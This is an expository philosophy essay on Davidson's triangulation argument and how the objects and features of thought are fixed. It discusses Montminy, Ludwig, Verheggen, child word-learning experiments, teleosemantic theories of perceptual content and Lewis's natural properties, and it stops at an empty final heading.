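Suppose Robinson is still alone and sees a banana hit an orange. The banana already has an effect that the stimulation in his eyes lacks, before Friday arrives. An onlooker could pick out the thing that both hit the orange and caused Robinson to speak. This doesn't show that Robinson's word refers to that thing, because it doesn't explain how his word is connected with one link of the causal chain rather than another. Friday's arrival only gives the banana one more effect that the stimulation lacks. Robinson might say that by "banana" he means the common cause of his response and Friday's, but then we would have to ask what he means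 by "common cause".

To show that this matters, Montminy constructs a complete rival interpretation, on which "banana" refers to stimulations originating from bananas rather than to bananas themselves. A stimulation of this kind must really come from a banana, so light from a wax banana doesn't count. He also counts any stimulation that a banana is disposed to produce, even if the banana is inside a block of concrete. In his view, there is therefore a stimulation of the right kind if and only if there is a banana, so "There is a banana" is true in the same circumstances on either interpretation.

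Robinson also says "This banana is ripe", and a stimulation can't be ripe. Montminy replies to this objection that we can change the meaning of "is ripe" too, so that it applies to stimulations originating from ripe things. A banana is ripe exactly when the stimulations from it originate from something ripe, so this sentence also keeps its truth conditions. "Friday is responding to this banana" becomes a sentence about stimulations from Friday and from the banana, and it is true exactly when Friday is responding to the banana. Because one banana produces many stimulations, we also need to adjust how we count. If "the same banana" means "from the same banana", two bananas still count as two.

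Montminy's weakest step concerns the banana in the concrete. The banana may be disposed to produce a stimulation that never occurs, and it is odd to say that such a stimulation exists. We can avoid this difficulty by using births instead of stimulations. Every cow has exactly one birth, so we could take "cow" to refer to the birth of a cow, "brown" to apply to the births of brown things, and "in the field" to apply to the births of things that are now in the field. "There's a brown cow in the field" is then true whenever it was true before, but it is now about an event that may have happened years ago on another farm. The same method can therefore make a sentence be about something earlier in the causal chain as well as something later.

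We couldn't determine from any observation which interpretation is correct. An interpreter's evidence is which sentences Robinson accepts and in what circumstances, and the two interpretations make each of his sentences true in the same circumstances. If he calls a wax banana a banana, he is wrong on both interpretations. Asking him whether he means the fruit or the stimulation wouldn't settle it, because he would answer in words, and we can reinterpret those too. The cow-and-gate test doesn't help either. It distinguishes the cow's being in the field from the gate's being open because one can occur without the other. But a cow can't be in the field without having been born, so "a cow is in the field" and "the birth of something now in the field" have the same probability in every case.

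Triangulation doesn't add the missing evidence, because we can reinterpret Friday's words in the same way as Robinson's. Ludwig makes a similar argument. He imagines exact copies of two English-speaking friends coming into existence by a fluke on opposite sides of an island. If we can interpret each copy alone in some radically different way, we should expect the two strange interpretations to fit together when the copies meet, just as the ordinary ones do. Montminy's scheme is an interpretation of this kind.

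Two objections to Montminy appeal to how people actually interpret each other. The first is that, under the principle of charity, an interpreter should assume that Robinson is responding to the same things she would, and she responds to bananas. Montminy answers that charity only requires her to translate his word "banana" by her own. The translation can't show that his word refers to bananas rather than stimulations unless hers does, and we can reinterpret hers in the same way.

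The other objection is that his scheme gives Robinson needlessly complicated thoughts, because nobody could think about stimulations from bananas without first being able to think about bananas. Montminy replies that nothing about Robinson becomes more complicated. Robinson has the same brain, habits and tendencies to accept one sentence because he accepts another. Only our description of what his words refer to has changed. This would be true even if he thought in an inner language, since we could reinterpret its symbols too. The reply seems right if only facts about use and surroundings settle meaning, as Davidson held.

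Montminy doesn't conclude that nobody has thoughts. He points out that Davidson had long accepted a similar result from Quine, that no evidence can show whether "banana" refers to bananas or to undetached parts of bananas. Davidson called this the inscrutability of reference, treated it as a normal feature of language, and still believed that people have thoughts. Montminy sees no reason for Davidson to worry more when the choice is between bananas and stimulations. We can still truly say that "banana" refers to bananas, since that sentence is true on both interpretations, and in that sense we still know what the word refers to. But if the uncertainty is harmless for Robinson and Friday together, it is also harmless for Robinson alone, and Davidson can no longer use his argument from distance to show that a solitary man can't think.

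Ludwig saw the same danger for Davidson but drew a different conclusion. If Davidson treats the remaining choice between causes as mere indeterminacy, he has no reason to deny thoughts to a solitary creature, whose thoughts would just be indeterminate too. Ludwig adds that there must be some limit on which interpretations are acceptable, because if Davidson could excuse any failure to find a belief's object as indeterminacy, the claim that behaviour and surroundings settle what people think would lose its force.

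Both are right, because they are concerned with different choices. The choice in Montminy's scheme is harmless because it never changes whether a belief is true. Robinson's belief has a different object on each interpretation but the same content, in the sense that the same circumstances make it true. But the choice between a cow and an open gate can change whether a belief is true. When the gate is open and the field is empty, the woman's belief is true if it is about the gate and false if it is about a cow. The same goes for the flood and the old film. We can't treat these choices as harmless indeterminacy, because we would then have to say that nothing determines whether the woman or the viewers are mistaken.

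### Is distance a real problem?

Verheggen thinks the distance problem that worried Davidson "is not a problem", because we can rightly describe a creature as reacting to things in its environment even if it has never triangulated. As Ludwig presents her argument, two observers see a table from different places, so they share a similar cause and not exactly the same one. But a solitary person can also meet similar causes, by walking round the table or by looking at it and then touching it. So if similar causes are enough when there are two people, they should also be enough when there is only one.

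According to Verheggen, an interpreter never has to choose between the cow and the speaker's retina, because she already takes the speaker's utterances to be caused by things in their surroundings that also affect her. She still has to work out which feature of the cow he is talking about, and Verheggen considers this the real problem.

Montminy would say that Verheggen takes for granted that the interpreter's own words refer to things in the field. *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller* (Verheggen 2020) suggests how she might answer. She denies that we could discover what people mean by watching them from outside without talking to them, and she thinks that only people who already speak and think can explain how words get their meanings. From that position, we have no reason to wonder whether we have all been talking about stimulations. This is a fair answer to Montminy, since his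 alternative makes no difference to what anyone says or to whether it is true. Its drawback is that Davidson introduced the triangle to explain how one cause comes to be the right one, and on this answer we assume from the start that our words are about things like cows.

Verheggen's argument is weaker when the candidate causes are all in the environment. The gate, the cow, the screen and the flood are all distal, so an interpreter who looks only for distal causes still has to choose among them. Choosing between the television screen and the flood is part of the distance problem, because the flood is an earlier link in the same causal chain. Verheggen could say that the choice belongs to the problem of which feature the speaker has in mind, but the flood is not a feature of the screen.

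In practice, we do choose correctly among these links, by finding out what people would take back. If someone tells the two viewers that the film is ten years old, they withdraw "There's been a flood", although the pictures on the screen haven't changed. If their belief had been about the pictures, they would have had nothing to withdraw. Likewise, the woman at the gate keeps her belief when she learns that someone has shut the gate, but gives it up when she learns that the cow is a plaster model, even though the same light is reaching her eyes.

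Talking to people is the easiest way to find this out, and such talk is close to the conversations that Verheggen thinks give words their meanings. But the evidence comes from how a person's response changes when she learns more, not from where her causal history meets somebody else's. Robinson could provide some of this evidence alone, by walking up to a plaster cow, tapping it and no longer calling it a cow.

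## Which feature of the shared cause is the belief about?

The aspect problem remains even when we know that two people are responding to the same animal. Suppose one of them says "rabbit" when a rabbit appears. Her belief could be about a rabbit, a furry thing, a four-legged thing, a rabbit-shaped surface or rabbit parts.

Some of these candidates are easy to rule out. If a cat walks past and the speaker denies that it is a rabbit, she doesn't use "rabbit" for furry things in general. Ludwig calls this an application of John Stuart Mill's methods. We look for a feature that is present when she applies the word and absent when she doesn't. Verheggen adds that we should compare "rabbit" with the speaker's other words. If she has one word for furry things and another for four-legged things, "rabbit" probably means something else.

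But Mill's methods only help us choose among features we have already thought of, and there are too many to list. Suppose the speaker has told us whether each of a hundred animals is a rabbit, and we haven't asked her about ten others. Each of the ten might or might not belong with the rabbits, so 2¹⁰, or 1,024, groupings fit everything she has said. Each further answer halves the number, but with twenty animals left to ask about there would be more than a million groupings, and she could always meet more animals. Each grouping corresponds to a property, although usually a clumsy one, such as being a rabbit or the grey cat from next door. Philosophers call such a property disjunctive because it consists of alternatives joined by "or".

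The best-known odd property is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue". Let's say a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every green thing a child has seen so far is also grue, so her lessons in the word "green" fit both properties equally well. In a passage Davidson quotes, Kripke wondered whether we could understand someone who learned "green" in the usual way and then used it to mean "grue".

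Undetached rabbit parts pass every test of this kind, but choosing them over rabbits never affects whether a sentence is true. Choosing a rabbit-shaped surface over a rabbit does affect it, as with the cow and the plaster model.

Describing the cause more carefully doesn't solve the problem. Verheggen points out that if we say the speaker is talking about a kind of animal, we still have to explain what connects the word "animal" with animals rather than with their shapes or colours. Finding the right object isn't enough either. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus, but someone who doesn't know this can be thrilled to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus. An interpreter who records only that both names refer to Venus can't explain the thrill.

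### How we are built

Davidson's answer starts from what people find alike. In *Epistemology Externalized*, in a passage that Ludwig quotes, he asked what makes some similarities relevant. He replied that we find some things easy to group together "because of the way we are constructed", and that evolution had something to do with it. We group rabbits together, and we do the same with other people's utterances of "rabbit". We don't group grue things this way, so nobody teaches or learns a word for them in the ordinary way.

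In *Externalisms*, Davidson said that we are born able to recognise faces, colours, shapes and objects, even though what reaches our eyes changes with the light and the angle. He suspected that at first we are better at grouping the appearances of rabbits in general than at recognising a particular rabbit when it returns. A child's first words are for things she could already tell apart. He concluded that we learn to speak from creatures very like ourselves and couldn't learn from creatures very unlike us.

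However, Davidson wanted to explain how anyone comes to have concepts at all. If we explain a creature's concepts by appealing to what we find natural, we rely on what we wanted to explain. He thought triangulation helped because the creatures in the triangle do the grouping themselves, as the two lionesses do. He contrasted a participant who observes another participant with "an external commentator slipping in his categories".

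The example of the lionesses leaves a difficulty unresolved. A monkey that hides whenever it hears another monkey's eagle call treats the calls as alike, whether or not a zoologist is watching. But it probably doesn't hide in exactly the same way each time. It may run behind a rock one day and into a bush the next, and somebody or something has to make these count as the same response.

### Ludwig's dilemma

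Ludwig asks whose groupings we may use to work out what a creature is thinking about. Davidson held that meaning and thought depend on facts about behaviour and surroundings that we can state without mentioning anyone's mind. If we use only those facts, nothing favours rabbits over the disjunctive groupings. Some rough law will connect the speaker's response with "a rabbit or the grey cat from next door", just as another connects it with rabbits. We can also group her responses in many ways, and adding a second speaker doesn't help, because the same is true of that speaker's responses.

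If we use the groupings that seem natural to us, we can dismiss the strange ones. But Ludwig objects that we are then relying on facts about our own psychology, which we didn't learn by observing ourselves as a radical interpreter would. So the public facts weren't enough on their own. We are also assuming that the other creature finds the same things alike. This is reasonable for other people, but our evidence for it comes from experience, and nothing in the idea of a thinker guarantees it. Many animals notice smells and sounds that we miss, and species differ in the colours that stand out to them. A thinking creature might even sort its surroundings by changes in magnetic fields. We would also need experiments to find out whether AI systems share our similarity classes.

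The objection to using our own groupings seems weaker than the objection to using only non-mental facts, because we can find out what a creature treats as alike by observing its behaviour. Suppose we train a pigeon to peck at a red disc, and without further training it also pecks at an orange disc but not at a green one. We have learned something about how the pigeon groups colours, whichever groupings seem natural to us, and we could learn about people in the same way. Davidson wrote in *Three Varieties of Knowledge* that "similarity of response" was the objective criterion for this kind of grouping.

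But to use this criterion, we have to count the pigeon's two pecks as the same response, even though they differ in force, angle and timing. If we rely on another pigeon to group the pecks, we have to say when that pigeon's own responses are the same. Two creatures can each provide the standard for the other's responses, but there is still no standard for the pair. So Ludwig's point about non-mental facts still holds. At best, a pair of creatures built like us will usually group things as we would.

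Even if we knew exactly which things a speaker treats as alike, we could only narrow what she may be thinking about to a short list. We would also need to know which of her responses are mistakes, as in the case of the woman who says "cow" to plaster models.

### Settling the feature in conversation

Verheggen agrees with Ludwig that we can't tell which feature a belief is about by observing behaviour from outside, however many creatures we observe. Ludwig concludes that trying to understand thought entirely from the outside is a mistake, whereas Verheggen concludes that the speakers must settle which feature it is themselves, by talking to each other.

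Suppose two people who both use the word "rabbit" come across a hare. One calls it a rabbit and the other disagrees. After discussing its long ears and where it sleeps, they agree to use "rabbit" only for animals that live in burrows. Their agreement settles part of what the word means, but they can still both be wrong about whether the next animal they see lives in a burrow. Verheggen relies on this difference when she says that speakers decide together the conditions under which a word is correct, but do not decide when those conditions hold.

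The obvious objection is that these two people could not have had this conversation unless they already had thoughts about ears and burrows. Verheggen accepts this. She says we can't describe how speakers fix the causes of their utterances without treating them as people who already mean something. This makes her account circular, but she denies that the circularity is vicious. She is only giving necessary conditions for meaning, such as a history of exchanges of this kind, and is not trying to build meaning out of something simpler.

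Verheggen doesn't think we can avoid the problem by looking inside the speaker's mind. A mental picture of a rabbit could represent a furry animal or an animal sitting down. We would have to explain what makes it a picture of one rather than the other, and two people can't both look at it to find out.

Verheggen's account is not trivial, since it implies that someone who has always been alone can't mean anything. A similar account of money might say that nothing is money unless people treat some things as money. That would be true and would rule some things out, but it wouldn't explain how the first coin became money. Verheggen can explain how two speakers exclude hares from "rabbit" once they can talk about burrows, but not how the first words came to be about one feature rather than another. Even talk about burrows works only because both speakers see burrows as similar to one another.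 If one of them grouped burrows with some strange selection of other holes, they might agree that day and not discover the difference for years, if ever.

### Does a second person help?

Ludwig and Verheggen debated this in 2020, in a journal symposium on *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument*, a book by Verheggen and Robert Myers. In one of Verheggen's examples, a woman who has always been alone regularly picks blackberries from a certain bush, but one day the bush she comes to is bare. She could decide that she was wrong to expect berries on her usual bush, or that she has taken a wrong turn and this is a different bush. According to Verheggen, whichever she decides will be right as far as she is concerned. If two people disagree about whether it is the same bush, neither can settle the matter just by saying so.

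Ludwig replies that the woman will often learn from the consequences of her decisions that she was wrong. For example, if she decides that she took a wrong turn, she may retrace her steps and arrive back at the same bare bush. He also points out that two people can't disagree about a bush unless they already have beliefs about it. If we allow them beliefs at the start, we should allow the solitary woman beliefs too.

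Verheggen answers that she does grant everyone these beliefs at the start, for the sake of argument. She then asks who could have the idea of a truth that doesn't depend on their own opinion. Two people could have it, because they can resolve a disagreement in a way that isn't up to either of them. The solitary woman couldn't, so we have to stop assuming that she has these beliefs.

Ludwig wants to compare the two cases without assuming that anyone in them can think. He supposes that one of the copies he imagined on the island, Robin, is alone. She arranges rocks on the beach to spell "HELP" and seems to recognise a blackberry bush by a nearby rock shaped like a duck's head. He thinks we could interpret her just as we would interpret a castaway. Suppose a similar copy, Friday, then comes along and seems to insist that the rock by their old bush looked like a rabbit. The pattern of behaviour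 becomes more complicated, but Ludwig can't see what it now contains that was missing before.

Verheggen thinks that the example begs the question, since it gives Robin the behaviour of an English speaker without explaining how she could have acquired a language. She adds that we couldn't interpret Robin and Friday just by watching them either.

This last point concedes to Ludwig that Friday's arrival doesn't make the feature any clearer to an observer. Verheggen has to say that his arrival makes the feature definite for Robin and Friday themselves. Her reason is that a solitary person's verdict is always up to that person. But two people can also agree on a wrong answer, for example if they both forget the way. Verheggen would rightly say that once they have settled what counts as the same bush, the facts determine whether this is it. The same would be true of a solitary person who could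 settle what counts as the same bush, and Verheggen needs a separate reason to think that a solitary person can't. Disagreement gives people a motive to draw boundaries more exactly and lets them catch each other's mistakes, but it does not follow that there would be no boundaries without it.

Myers wrote the half of the book on values. In his contribution to the symposium, *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Paul Hurley*, Myers (2020) responded to Ludwig's questions about desire and left the question of the second person to Verheggen. He also argued that people can triangulate on what is worth doing only if some properties are both values and causes. The same problem would then arise, since two people who admire an action may admire different features of it.

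Jason Bridges objects to an earlier step in Davidson's argument. In *Locating Thought* (2001), he distinguished two claims that externalists make. The first is that a thinker's causal relations to the world help determine which thoughts she has. The second, stronger claim is that she couldn't think about the world at all without certain causal relations to it. In *Davidson's Transcendental Externalism* (2006), he found two arguments for the stronger claim in Davidson's work and rejected both because he thought they depended on a mistaken conception of animal life.

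His criticism matters here because Davidson held that, when an animal is alone, an onlooker has to decide which of its responses are alike. But a fox that chases rabbits and ignores stones seems to sort them for itself, because it can eat only the rabbits. If so, it doesn't need a second fox to supply a standard of similarity, although its hunger alone may not distinguish rabbits from hares.

### Joint attention

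The philosopher C. J. L. Talmage raised another objection to appealing to a second person. If two people already find the same things alike, the second adds nothing to what the first can do alone, and if they don't, appealing to the second doesn't help. Brinck (2004), in *Joint attention, triangulation and radical interpretation*, replied that finding things alike in perception is different from grouping them under a word. Perceptual categories depend on a creature's own body and on what it can do with things. Speakers need shared categories that they can apply to things out of sight. Brinck thought the move from perceptual categories to shared ones required a second person.

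However, Brinck found a dilemma in Davidson's account of triangulation. If triangulation requires no thought, it can't explain how two people come to focus on the same feature. If it requires each of them to have beliefs about the other's beliefs, an interpreter can't use it to begin understanding a stranger. For example, a wave of the hand may be a greeting or a way of keeping cool. To group today's wave with yesterday's, the interpreter needs some idea of what each was a response to, but that is what she hoped to learn by grouping them.

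Davidson thought that people generally notice the same things. Brinck replies that what stands out to someone depends on her expectations, which vary from person to person, and that sometimes nothing stands out. Suppose a speaker has seen someone hide an object in one of several identical boxes and wants to show a friend which one. No box stands out to the friend, but he can find the right one by following her eyes.

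Brinck's solution is joint attention, in which two people deliberately attend to the same thing and attend to each other as they do so. She gives three conditions for it:

- Each treats the other's attention as directed at something, even if that thing doesn't stand out.
- They make "attention contact", usually by meeting each other's eyes.
- They look back and forth between each other and the object.

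If the speaker glances at a passing dog, her friend can tell that the dog isn't what she wants to show him, because she doesn't look back and forth between him and the dog. Neither of them needs to think about anyone's beliefs. The philosopher Paul Grice analysed communication in terms of a speaker who intends her hearer to recognise her intention. On Brinck's version, she only has to intend that he look at the box because he has noticed her looking at it.

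This account plausibly explains how an interpreter can get started without a shared language, but it helps more with finding the object than the feature. Two people can look at the same box while one thinks about its colour and the other about its lid. Brinck accepts that joint attention picks out something less specific than a concept does, and she leaves the rest to later interpretation. Her account also doesn't meet Ludwig's demand for non-mental facts, since people who treat each other's attention as directed at a box already have minds of some kind.

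### How children narrow the options

The psychologist Dare Baldwin tested whether infants use a speaker's attention in this way. For *Infants' Contribution to the Achievement of Joint Reference* (1991), she taught infants aged 16 to 19 months made-up names for new toys. In one condition, the experimenter looked at and named the toy the infant was already looking at. In the other, she waited until the infant was looking at one toy, then looked at and named a different one. Infants who connected the word with whatever they were looking at themselves would learn the wrong name in the second condition. The infants did not make this mistake. They often looked up at the speaker when they heard the word and followed her gaze. In studies Baldwin published in 1993, infants of 18 to 19 months learned the correct name even when they had been looking at the wrong toy. Infants a couple of months younger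 avoided the wrong name but did not reliably learn the right one.

Well before children can discuss what a word means, they attach it to what the speaker is attending to, even if something else has caught their own attention. This supports Brinck's view of how interpretation begins. But an infant who has identified the toy the speaker is naming still has to decide which other things have the same name.

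Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones studied that decision in *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning* (1988). They showed two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults a small blue wooden U, about two inches across, called it "a dax", and asked which other objects were daxes. All three groups relied on shape more than on size or texture. They tended to accept a U of a different material, or one about two feet across, and to reject an object of the same size and material with a different shape. This preference was stronger in three-year-olds than in two-year-olds, and much stronger in adults. The children relied on shape far less when the experimenters gave the object no name and asked which things went together. In a later study, the same researchers added eyes to the objects, and three-year-olds paid attention to texture as well as shape, possibly because they took the objects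 for animals.

Some of this preference seems to come from learning words. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (2002), Smith and colleagues followed 17-month-olds for nine weeks. Some of the children repeatedly played with objects from made-up categories and heard their names. Each category had its own shape. These children began to extend new names by shape earlier than children usually do, and they learned names for objects outside the laboratory faster than children without this training.

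People therefore begin with only a few groupings when they hear a new word, and other people's speech helps to determine which ones. So Davidson's appeal to how we are built is incomplete, and there is some support for Verheggen's view that talking to others affects which similarities count. But the infants in these experiments picked up a pattern in the names they heard, without negotiating with anyone. This is closer to the conditioning that Davidson believed comes before thought.

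The experiments can't answer Ludwig, because the researchers classified the children's choices by shape, size and texture, categories that people already find natural. The choices fit countless disjunctive categories equally well. The experiments also don't show whether a child who calls every U-shaped object a dax is thinking of the shape itself or of a kind of object that usually has that shape. To find out, we would have to see which objects she stops calling daxes when she learns more about them.

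All these children also had teachers, so we can't infer from their behaviour whether someone who had never had one could think. And even if every human child extended names by shape, it wouldn't follow that every thinker must. Creatures that extended names by smell might talk to each other well and still find "dax" very hard to learn.

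## Can the right cause be found without an interpreter?

Davidson thought that a solitary creature's responses are not about anything in particular. Many other philosophers think that facts about the creature, its history or the world determine the right cause, and that an interpreter only discovers it. If they are right, a man who has always lived alone can think about particular things, and triangulation is at most a good way to find out what those things are.

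We can compare their rules on one example. A man walking alone through long grass sees a snake, and his brain goes into a state that makes him jump back. We can call this his snake state without assuming it is about snakes. A rule should explain why the state is about the snake rather than the image on his retina, and preferably also why it is about a snake rather than any long, thin, winding thing.

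The simplest rule is that a state is about whatever accompanies it most reliably. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that rules of this kind select causes too close to the brain. For example, one region of the brain is active when people see faces, but activity in the nerve cells that feed the region probably accompanies its activity even more reliably, so the rule would make the region's activity about those cells. Likewise, a snake-shaped image accompanies the walker's snake state more reliably than snakes do, since a coil of rope can produce the image too.

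The rule also makes too much depend on how common things are. Droneflies are harmless but look like honeybees, so predators tend to avoid both. Suppose that of every 100 such insects a predator meets, 60 are droneflies and 40 are bees, and that 60% of each kind put its brain into the same state. Then 36 droneflies and 24 bees will trigger the state. Yet the state seems to be about bees, because otherwise we couldn't explain why the predator passes up harmless food. We also shouldn't be able to change what the predator represents just by killing some bees.

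Artiga and Sebastián suggest that we may need to appeal to function. On a common account, an organ's function is the effect that explains why natural selection preserved earlier organs of its kind. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping kept our ancestors alive, so only the pumping is a function. A heart that has stopped still has this function but fails to perform it. Similarly, the snake state might have the function of occurring when there is a snake, even if ropes trigger it more often.

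### Many routes to one snake

The American philosopher Fred Dretske used functions to explain error in 1986, but he found that functions alone did not settle whether a state is about a nearby cause or a more distant one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes his example, an ocean bacterium with tiny internal magnets. The magnets direct it towards magnetic north, which in its home waters leads down to mud with little oxygen, where it can live. A bar magnet held nearby can lure it upwards to its death. We could say that the magnets then misrepresented where the oxygen was, or equally that their function is to indicate the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. Natural selection favoured the magnets for indicating both, because they indicate the mud by indicating the field.

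Dretske therefore looked at creatures that can detect the same thing in several ways. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, gives the example of a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound. Suppose the walker can too. His snake state occurs both when he hears a rattle in the dark and when he sees a silent snake, so it isn't about the image on his retina or the vibration in his ear, since each is absent in one of those cases. The snake is the cause common to both.

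This is triangulation with two senses instead of two creatures, and it limits how near the cause can be in the same way. The two routes also share everything that brought the snake there, such as its mother, but function can help rule out these more remote causes. The walker's ancestors had to get away from the snake in front of them, regardless of what had happened to its mother.

Dretske saw that a state that seems to be about a snake might equally well be about anything on a list of stimuli, such as a snake-shaped image or a rattling in the ear. Adding more senses only makes the list longer, and something on it still occurs before the state each time.

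He replied that some creatures can keep learning to respond to new stimuli. If the rat often smells rattlesnakes when it sees or hears them, the smell alone may come to trigger the state. Any list of the stimuli that trigger the state may therefore become incomplete, even though the snake stays the same. So if the state is about the same thing all along, that thing can't be a fixed list of stimuli.

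Barry Loewer objected that learning continues until death, so the list isn't complete until then. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he thought Dretske might appeal to routes the creature could have learned, but wasn't sure this would work. Garson has a better answer. He argues that the mechanism shared by the whole species has the function of producing the state in response to whatever stimuli each rat learns to use, and that no shared mechanism has the function of responding to a particular list.

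This answers Loewer, but it doesn't show that the snake is the right cause. The rat learns to use the smell because the smell accompanies the sight or the sound, so we could still describe the mechanism's function without mentioning snakes, as responding to certain original stimuli and to anything that regularly accompanies them. To prefer the description that mentions snakes, we have to say what the learning is for. Dretske's reply also doesn't cover innate perception, which doesn't depend on learning new routes.

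### What the visual system is for

The philosopher Karen Neander proposed that a perceptual state is about whatever the perceptual system has the function of responding to by producing that state. She added a condition to settle distance. A state is about a cause C, and not about some nearer cause, if:

- natural selection favoured the system for producing the state in response to C; and
- if natural selection also favoured it for responding to the nearer cause, this was because responding to the nearer cause was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

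The walker's visual system responds to snakes by responding to snake-shaped patterns of light, not the other way round. So his state is about the snake. By the same reasoning, a perception of a banana is not about the stimulations originating from bananas that Montminy mentions.

Neander's rule requires a history, because a creature's functions depend on what helped its ancestors. Like Davidson, theorists who rely on such functions usually deny that Swampman has any thoughts. But this history need not include a conversation. The Robinson who has always lived alone still has ancestors, and his eyes have the same functions as anyone else's.

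Neander also had an answer to the aspect problem, based on research on toads. When a worm crawls past a toad, cells called T5(2) in the toad's brain become active, and the toad usually tries to catch the worm. A piece of cardboard has the same effect if it is small, elongated and moving lengthwise, but food that doesn't look like this does not. Neander concluded that the cells represent a small, elongated thing moving lengthwise. Toads have never been sensitive to whether something is food, so natural selection can't have favoured them for that sensitivity. On her view, a toad that snaps at cardboard has perceived it correctly. She can still allow for mistakes, as when a brain-damaged frog tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs.

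Ruth Millikan, another philosopher who relies on functions, thinks that a frog's corresponding state is about food. She asks what had to be true for the frog's use of the state to succeed, and snapping kept frogs alive only when there was food to catch. Paul Pietroski objected to her view with an invented species, the kimu. A mutation makes some kimu enjoy seeing red, so each morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan accepts that the kimu's state represents that there are fewer snorf in that direction. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would run into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Neander's rule makes the state about red, which seems a better account of what the kimu perceives.

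However, under her rule, perception can be wrong about very little. Suppose the animal in the grass is a slow worm, a legless lizard that looks much like a snake. If the walker's eyes respond only to its shape and movement, his visual state is accurate. His mistake is believing that he has seen a snake, and Neander did not offer her rule as an account of such beliefs.

Peter Schulte thought that Neander's condition about distance could also select a cause that is too distant. He imagined insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that, because they need potassium, evolved to snap only at the red ones. The toads respond to red as a means of responding to potassium, so by Neander's condition their visual state is about potassium. But she held that perception represents the visible surfaces of things, not their hidden properties.

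### A steady percept from a changing stimulus

In 2018, Schulte proposed that a perceptual state can be about something in the environment only if a constancy mechanism produces the state. Such a mechanism keeps a percept stable while the stimulus changes. For example, a sheet of paper looks white both in sunshine and in a dim room, although it reflects far more light into the eye in sunshine. Toads have a similar mechanism for size. An object one centimetre tall covers 2 degrees of a toad's view from about 29 centimetres away and 32 degrees from less than two centimetres away, but the toad's T5(2) cells normally respond to it at both distances.

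Schulte argued that in normal conditions an object of the right kind always precedes the cells' response, but no single kind of image does. He added that a state is about its most natural normal cause, by which he mainly meant the one we can describe without a long list of alternatives. If several causes are equally natural, the state is about the most immediate one. The walker sees the snake near and far, in sun and in shade, so describing the cause as an image would take a long list. On Schulte's rule, his state is therefore about the snake. The rule also implies that the toads that eat red insects perceive red, not potassium, because red is the more immediate cause.

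Garson made three objections. He argued that constancy is just one way of having many routes to the same thing. The walker who both sees and hears snakes has many routes too, and Schulte gave no separate reason for requiring constancy. Garson also thought Schulte had ruled out lists merely by stipulation, whereas Dretske had pointed to a real ability that makes the list open-ended. Finally, he argued that the red insects don't raise a problem about distance, because the red insect and the potassium-rich insect are the same insect and we are choosing between its properties.

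Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, rejected these criticisms and argued that Garson's version of Dretske's theory faces two problems of its own, one empirical and the other about response functions that change. Both worries seem to have some merit. A toad may be able to see worms without being able to learn new ways of detecting them. And if learning gives a mechanism new functions, we need to explain why its states are still about the same thing as before.

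Garson's last objection seems right about the insect example, which raises the aspect problem. But his reply wouldn't help us choose between a snake and its mother, which are different objects.

Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* raises a deeper difficulty by considering how constancy might work. If a white surface reflects all the light that falls on it and a grey one reflects half, a simple visual system could keep their colours constant by treating the brightest patch in view as white. The table shows how this would work in three kinds of lighting, using arbitrary units.

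| Light falling on the surfaces | Light from the white surface | Light from the grey surface | Which looks white |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 on both | 6 | 3 | The white one |
| 3 on both | 3 | 1.5 | The white one |
| 3 on white, 9 on grey | 3 | 4.5 | The grey one |

In the first two rows, the amount of light changes, but the light from the white surface is always the brightest light reaching the eye. So one nearby cause does stay constant, and we can describe it without a list. This cause depends on how one patch of light compares with another, but Balthazar denies that this makes it less natural than colour. An object's colour often depends on which energies of light its electrons can absorb, and that depends on how one energy level compares with another.

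The last row shows why the choice matters, because the viewer is suffering an illusion if the percept is about the surface but seeing correctly if it is about the brightest patch of light.

Balthazar seems to be right that constancy can't exclude nearby causes by itself. But Neander's distinction between means and ends can help, because the visual system finds the brightest patch in order to find white surfaces, not the reverse. We can use that distinction to settle which object a percept is about and treat the choice between red and potassium as a separate problem. So function deals fairly well with distance in perception, but less well with aspect. It doesn't yet explain what beliefs are about, since people who watch the news can believe there has been a flood in another country, even though nobody's eyes evolved to detect one there.

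### Natural properties

The American philosopher David Lewis, like Davidson, approached belief through interpretation, but his account doesn't need an actual interpreter. Lewis held that, of the countless ways to assign beliefs, desires and meanings to a person, the correct one best satisfies certain principles. It should make sense of what the person does and favour thoughts about natural properties.

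A property is natural to the extent that the things that have it really resemble one another. Electric charge is as natural as any property can be. Being a snake is less natural, but it is far more natural than being either a snake or the grey cat next door. Lewis holds that this ranking is a fact about the world and does not depend on what anyone finds similar.

Suppose the walker has never met the cat. Everything he has done and said about snakes fits both properties, but Lewis's rule favours snakes, just as it favours green over grue. The rule also avoids Ludwig's dilemma, because the groupings come neither from the creature's behaviour nor from our own psychology.

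Robert Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and inscrutability*, challenged the rule with an arithmetical interpretation. Logicians have shown that we can reinterpret any consistent set of sentences in a standard formal language so that they are all true of whole numbers. We could therefore take everything the walker accepts to be about numbers, with "snake" applying to some complicated set of them. Lewis measured a property's naturalness by the length of its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties such as charge. A definition of "snake" in those terms would be enormously long, and a definition of the set of numbers might be shorter. Drobňák (2022), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, explains that there might then be worlds much like ours in which the arithmetical interpretation is the best one.

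We could exclude numbers by requiring a belief's object to be one of its causes, since numbers can't cause beliefs. But we would still have to choose among the causes, and naturalness doesn't help much in deciding how far back in the causal chain the object is, because a pattern of light isn't obviously less natural than a snake. So Lewis's rule is most useful for the aspect problem, where the function rules are weakest.

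Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, also considers what he calls a parochial version of the rule, which ranks properties roughly by how simply we can define them in familiar terms, rather than in terms of fundamental physics. This makes "snake" simple again, but the ranking now depends on whose terms we use.

### The most reasonable interpretation

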